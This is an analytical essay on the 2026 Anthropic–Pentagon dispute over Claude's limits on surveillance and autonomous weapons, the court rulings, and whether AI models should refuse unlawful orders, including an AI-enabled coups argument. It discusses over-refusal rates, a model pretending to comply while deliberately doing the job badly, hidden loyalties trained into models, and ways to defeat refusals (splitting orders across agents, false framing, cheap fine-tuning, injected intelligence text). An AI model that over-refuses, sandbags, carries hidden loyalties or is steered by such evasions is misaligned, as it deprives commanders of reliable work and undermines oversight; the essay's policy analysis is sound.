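American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's large language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Both sides' documents appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

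Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing law. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also accepted publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the company also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". That objection may remain even after the models become good enough to resolve the technical one.

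Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, if it didn't agree by 27 February to supply Claude without the limits. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

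The Pentagon's fullest explanation is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, and that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". According to his later account, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

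People on both sides used "veto" and "control" for several different powers, which the table separates.

| Power | What it would let the supplier do | What the California record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off or altering a deployed model | Stop an operation under way | Anthropic can't do it, and the government no longer claims that it can |
| Granting exceptions by telephone | Approve or refuse a use as it comes up | Michael describes one meeting; the judge found no attempt to impose more than the usage limits |
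| Contract terms | Forbid some uses in advance | Real, but Anthropic can't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model |
| Training | Make the model more or less willing to do a task | Real, though the Pentagon and its contractors test each model before approving it |

A general who has to call a company for approval during an operation shares her authority with it. A contract term agreed beforehand is more like a rental agreement that forbids taking the car abroad, because she can plan around it and the Pentagon can use another supplier. But changing suppliers takes time, and Hegseth allowed six months for this change. A force that has built its plans on one model might not discover that a limit matters until a war has started.

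### Two courts, one record

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The Pentagon had used a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, saying "we are very close here". Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

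On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a second Pentagon designation, made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the court didn't have to reject the California judge's reading of the other statute. The majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

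Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority considered it enough that the model might fail to cooperate when lives were at stake, whatever Anthropic intended. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malice.

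The California ruling describes what seem to be the same incidents less alarmingly. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. These details weaken the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in particular, but the general worry remains, because an army would prefer not to discover a refusal during an operation, even if it can be fixed later.

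On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November. Until it decides, Anthropic can't take part in Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and defence contractors may use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk's summary of the split result.

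### What the vendor clause covers

In June, while both cases were pending, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which tells agencies to make sure no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations says many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

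The clause sensibly guards against remote shutdown. If the major's drones stop because a company's server has rejected a licence, an outsider has made a decision that was hers to make. But according to facts that nobody disputed in California, Claude already met this part of the rule.

The clause is less clear about limits that a company builds in before delivery. The words about knowledge and approval may apply only to modifying a system. In that case, a company can't keep any means of preventing the system's use, even one that the government accepted. If the words apply to the whole list, a company can train a model to refuse some requests as long as the Pentagon knew and agreed. The second reading makes more sense, because every useful model has been trained to behave in some ways and not others.

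### Democratic command against safety and law

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the democratic argument that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Nobody elected Anthropic, and if one company can rule out autonomous weapons, another can rule out helping a particular ally. The government would then have to negotiate its foreign policy with its suppliers.

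The safety argument is that a commander can't sensibly accept a risk she doesn't know about, and the maker often knows the most about how its product fails. Aircraft manufacturers set maximum speeds, and air forces don't regard this as a challenge to civilian control. But a speed limit is based on tests that the buyer can repeat. A company that wants the same deference should publish its error rates for the task it considers unsafe, so that the Pentagon can check whether the problem is real and whether it has gone away.

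"All lawful uses" is arguably a weaker legal safeguard than it seems, because the Pentagon can rewrite some of the relevant rules, such as Directive 3000.09, by itself. Civil-liberties groups distrust this arrangement, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

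The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that could interfere with an operation. It is much weaker against one that declines to sell for a certain purpose, because the government loses access to a product but none of its authority. The argument against declining would be stronger if there were only one capable supplier, or if all of them refused. Congress could then decide whether to compel them, so the decision would at least be made by people voters can remove.

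### A soldier's refusal and a model's

Soldiers can already refuse orders that almost anyone could see were criminal, though this doesn't entitle them to reconsider the war itself. Under American military law, orders are presumed lawful and soldiers disobey at their own risk, but the presumption doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, obedience is no defence to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. In 1973 an American military appeals court upheld the conviction of Lieutenant William Calley for murdering villagers at My Lai. The court asked whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that an order to kill them was illegal.

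A language model refuses because its developers trained it on examples of requests it should decline, and it extends the pattern to new ones. The commercial version of Claude also has separate safeguards that can intervene during use. The military version's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, so any refusal there has to come from training.

Even a small error rate would make such refusals hard to use. Suppose a planning model receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are manifestly unlawful. It refuses nine of those ten, and 1 percent of the rest:

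$$10 \times 0.9 = 9 \qquad\qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100$$

About 92 percent of the model's refusals are then mistakes, and officers would soon learn to override them all. If it wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, nine refusals in ten would be correct, but showing that the error rate is that low would take about 30,000 lawful test orders without a wrong refusal. Models have had much higher error rates. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and it refused more than a third. Newer models do better, but military work is full of lawful requests that sound dangerous.

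People can also deceive a model more easily than a soldier at the scene. The soldiers at My Lai could see whom they were shooting, whereas a model has only the information it is given. An officer could tell it that a real strike was an exercise. He could also split an unlawful order so that one agent lists the vehicles on a road, another calculates flight times and a third assigns drones. No agent's part would give it grounds to refuse. Distributing a task therefore weakens this safeguard even if every agent is well trained, so a component that receives the whole order, such as the orchestrator, has to check it.

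Whoever holds a copy of the model can also retrain it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, removed many of its refusals. An enemy might instead want the model to refuse lawful orders. If he could insert text into the intelligence reports given to the model, he might cause it to misidentify a lawful strike as a massacre.

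The source of a rule for refusing orders matters as much as its accuracy. Legislators and judges publicly define a soldier's duty, and a court can decide afterwards whether he was right. A model's rule comes from a company or from whoever retrained the model. Soldiers also judge orders individually, and each risks prison for a bad judgment. Because copies of a model make much the same judgment and face no punishment, a mistake in training can stop a whole force at once or let all of it take part in a crime.

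It would be safer to treat a model's refusal as an alarm. The model would decline openly and give its reason, and a named officer outside the operation, perhaps with a lawyer's advice, could confirm or overrule the refusal on the record. The force would still have a single authority because a superior could settle the disagreement. This could work for planning tomorrow's strike, but not for a drone five seconds from its target. The refusal has to be open because if the model pretended to comply and deliberately did the job badly, the commander would unknowingly rely on flawed work.

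### Obedient machines and coups

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a machine that never refuses is dangerous in itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To seize or keep power illegally, a leader has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and the expectation that they will puts many leaders off.
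3. AI that can do their jobs makes their cooperation unnecessary.
4. If that AI obeys one person, he can attempt a coup with very few accomplices.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the first two steps. Hardliners sent special forces to prepare an assault on the Russian parliament building, but officers balked, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obeyed whoever held the command codes would presumably have attacked.

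The danger exists even if AI replaces only part of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stood aside. Davidson and his co-authors worry that an insider at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that this loyalty might survive testing and pass to later models it helped to build. They also worry that a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a coup.

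The lack of a superior at the top is a real problem for single-authority command. A superior can remove a captain who goes wrong, but the only remaining check on the top commander is that subordinates may refuse orders. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective", but that definition can't itself prevent an unlawful drone strike. The argument is weakest at present in claiming that drones remove the need for subordinates. A single drone strike in Ukraine takes several people, and the swarm at Fort Campbell needed a team to change its batteries. However, armies are working hard to reduce those numbers, for reasons unrelated to coups.

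Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments write rules against using AI to help with a coup, train models to follow them, and have independent experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They want strong security so that nobody can secretly alter a model. They also propose sharing access to powerful AI among several institutions, so that the executive doesn't have all of it, and making military systems follow the law instead of one person's orders. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a plotter would also endanger himself, because he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him. With few people available to control it, a system with its own aims could easily keep that power.

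Some of these safeguards would give others a veto, and the usual military objection is that vetoes are slow. That objection is decisive when launching an interceptor, but much weaker for the actions a coup would require. A second consent could be required for only a few actions that normally take hours or days, such as deploying armed machines inside the country or changing whose orders they accept. These actions might be urgent in an invasion, so the law would need an emergency procedure, which someone plotting a coup would try to use.

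Deadlock is partly a matter of numbers. If five people must all agree, and each wrongly refuses 5 percent of proper requests, nearly 23 percent of proper requests fail. If any three of the five are enough, the share falls to

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.12\%$$

If three approvers must all consent, and each wrongly approves 5 percent of improper requests, all three will wrongly approve only 1 in 8,000, provided they judge independently. Five officials who all owe their jobs to the president provide less protection than five independent ones, and five copies of one model provide about as much as one copy. Nobody should need a second person's consent to stop an action, since they can usually reverse a mistaken halt.

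The objection about legitimacy is the hardest to answer. In September 1993, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, dissolved parliament. The constitutional court ruled that he had acted illegally, and parliament named his vice president in his place. After two weeks of confrontation and street fighting, tanks shelled the parliament building on Yeltsin's orders. A model trained to follow the law would have had to choose between two people who each claimed to be the lawful president. Obeying Yeltsin would have meant defying the court, while refusing everyone would have helped whichever side had more soldiers. Allowing the model to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders would prevent most mistaken refusals, but a plotter with competent lawyers would try to keep his orders from looking manifestly unlawful.
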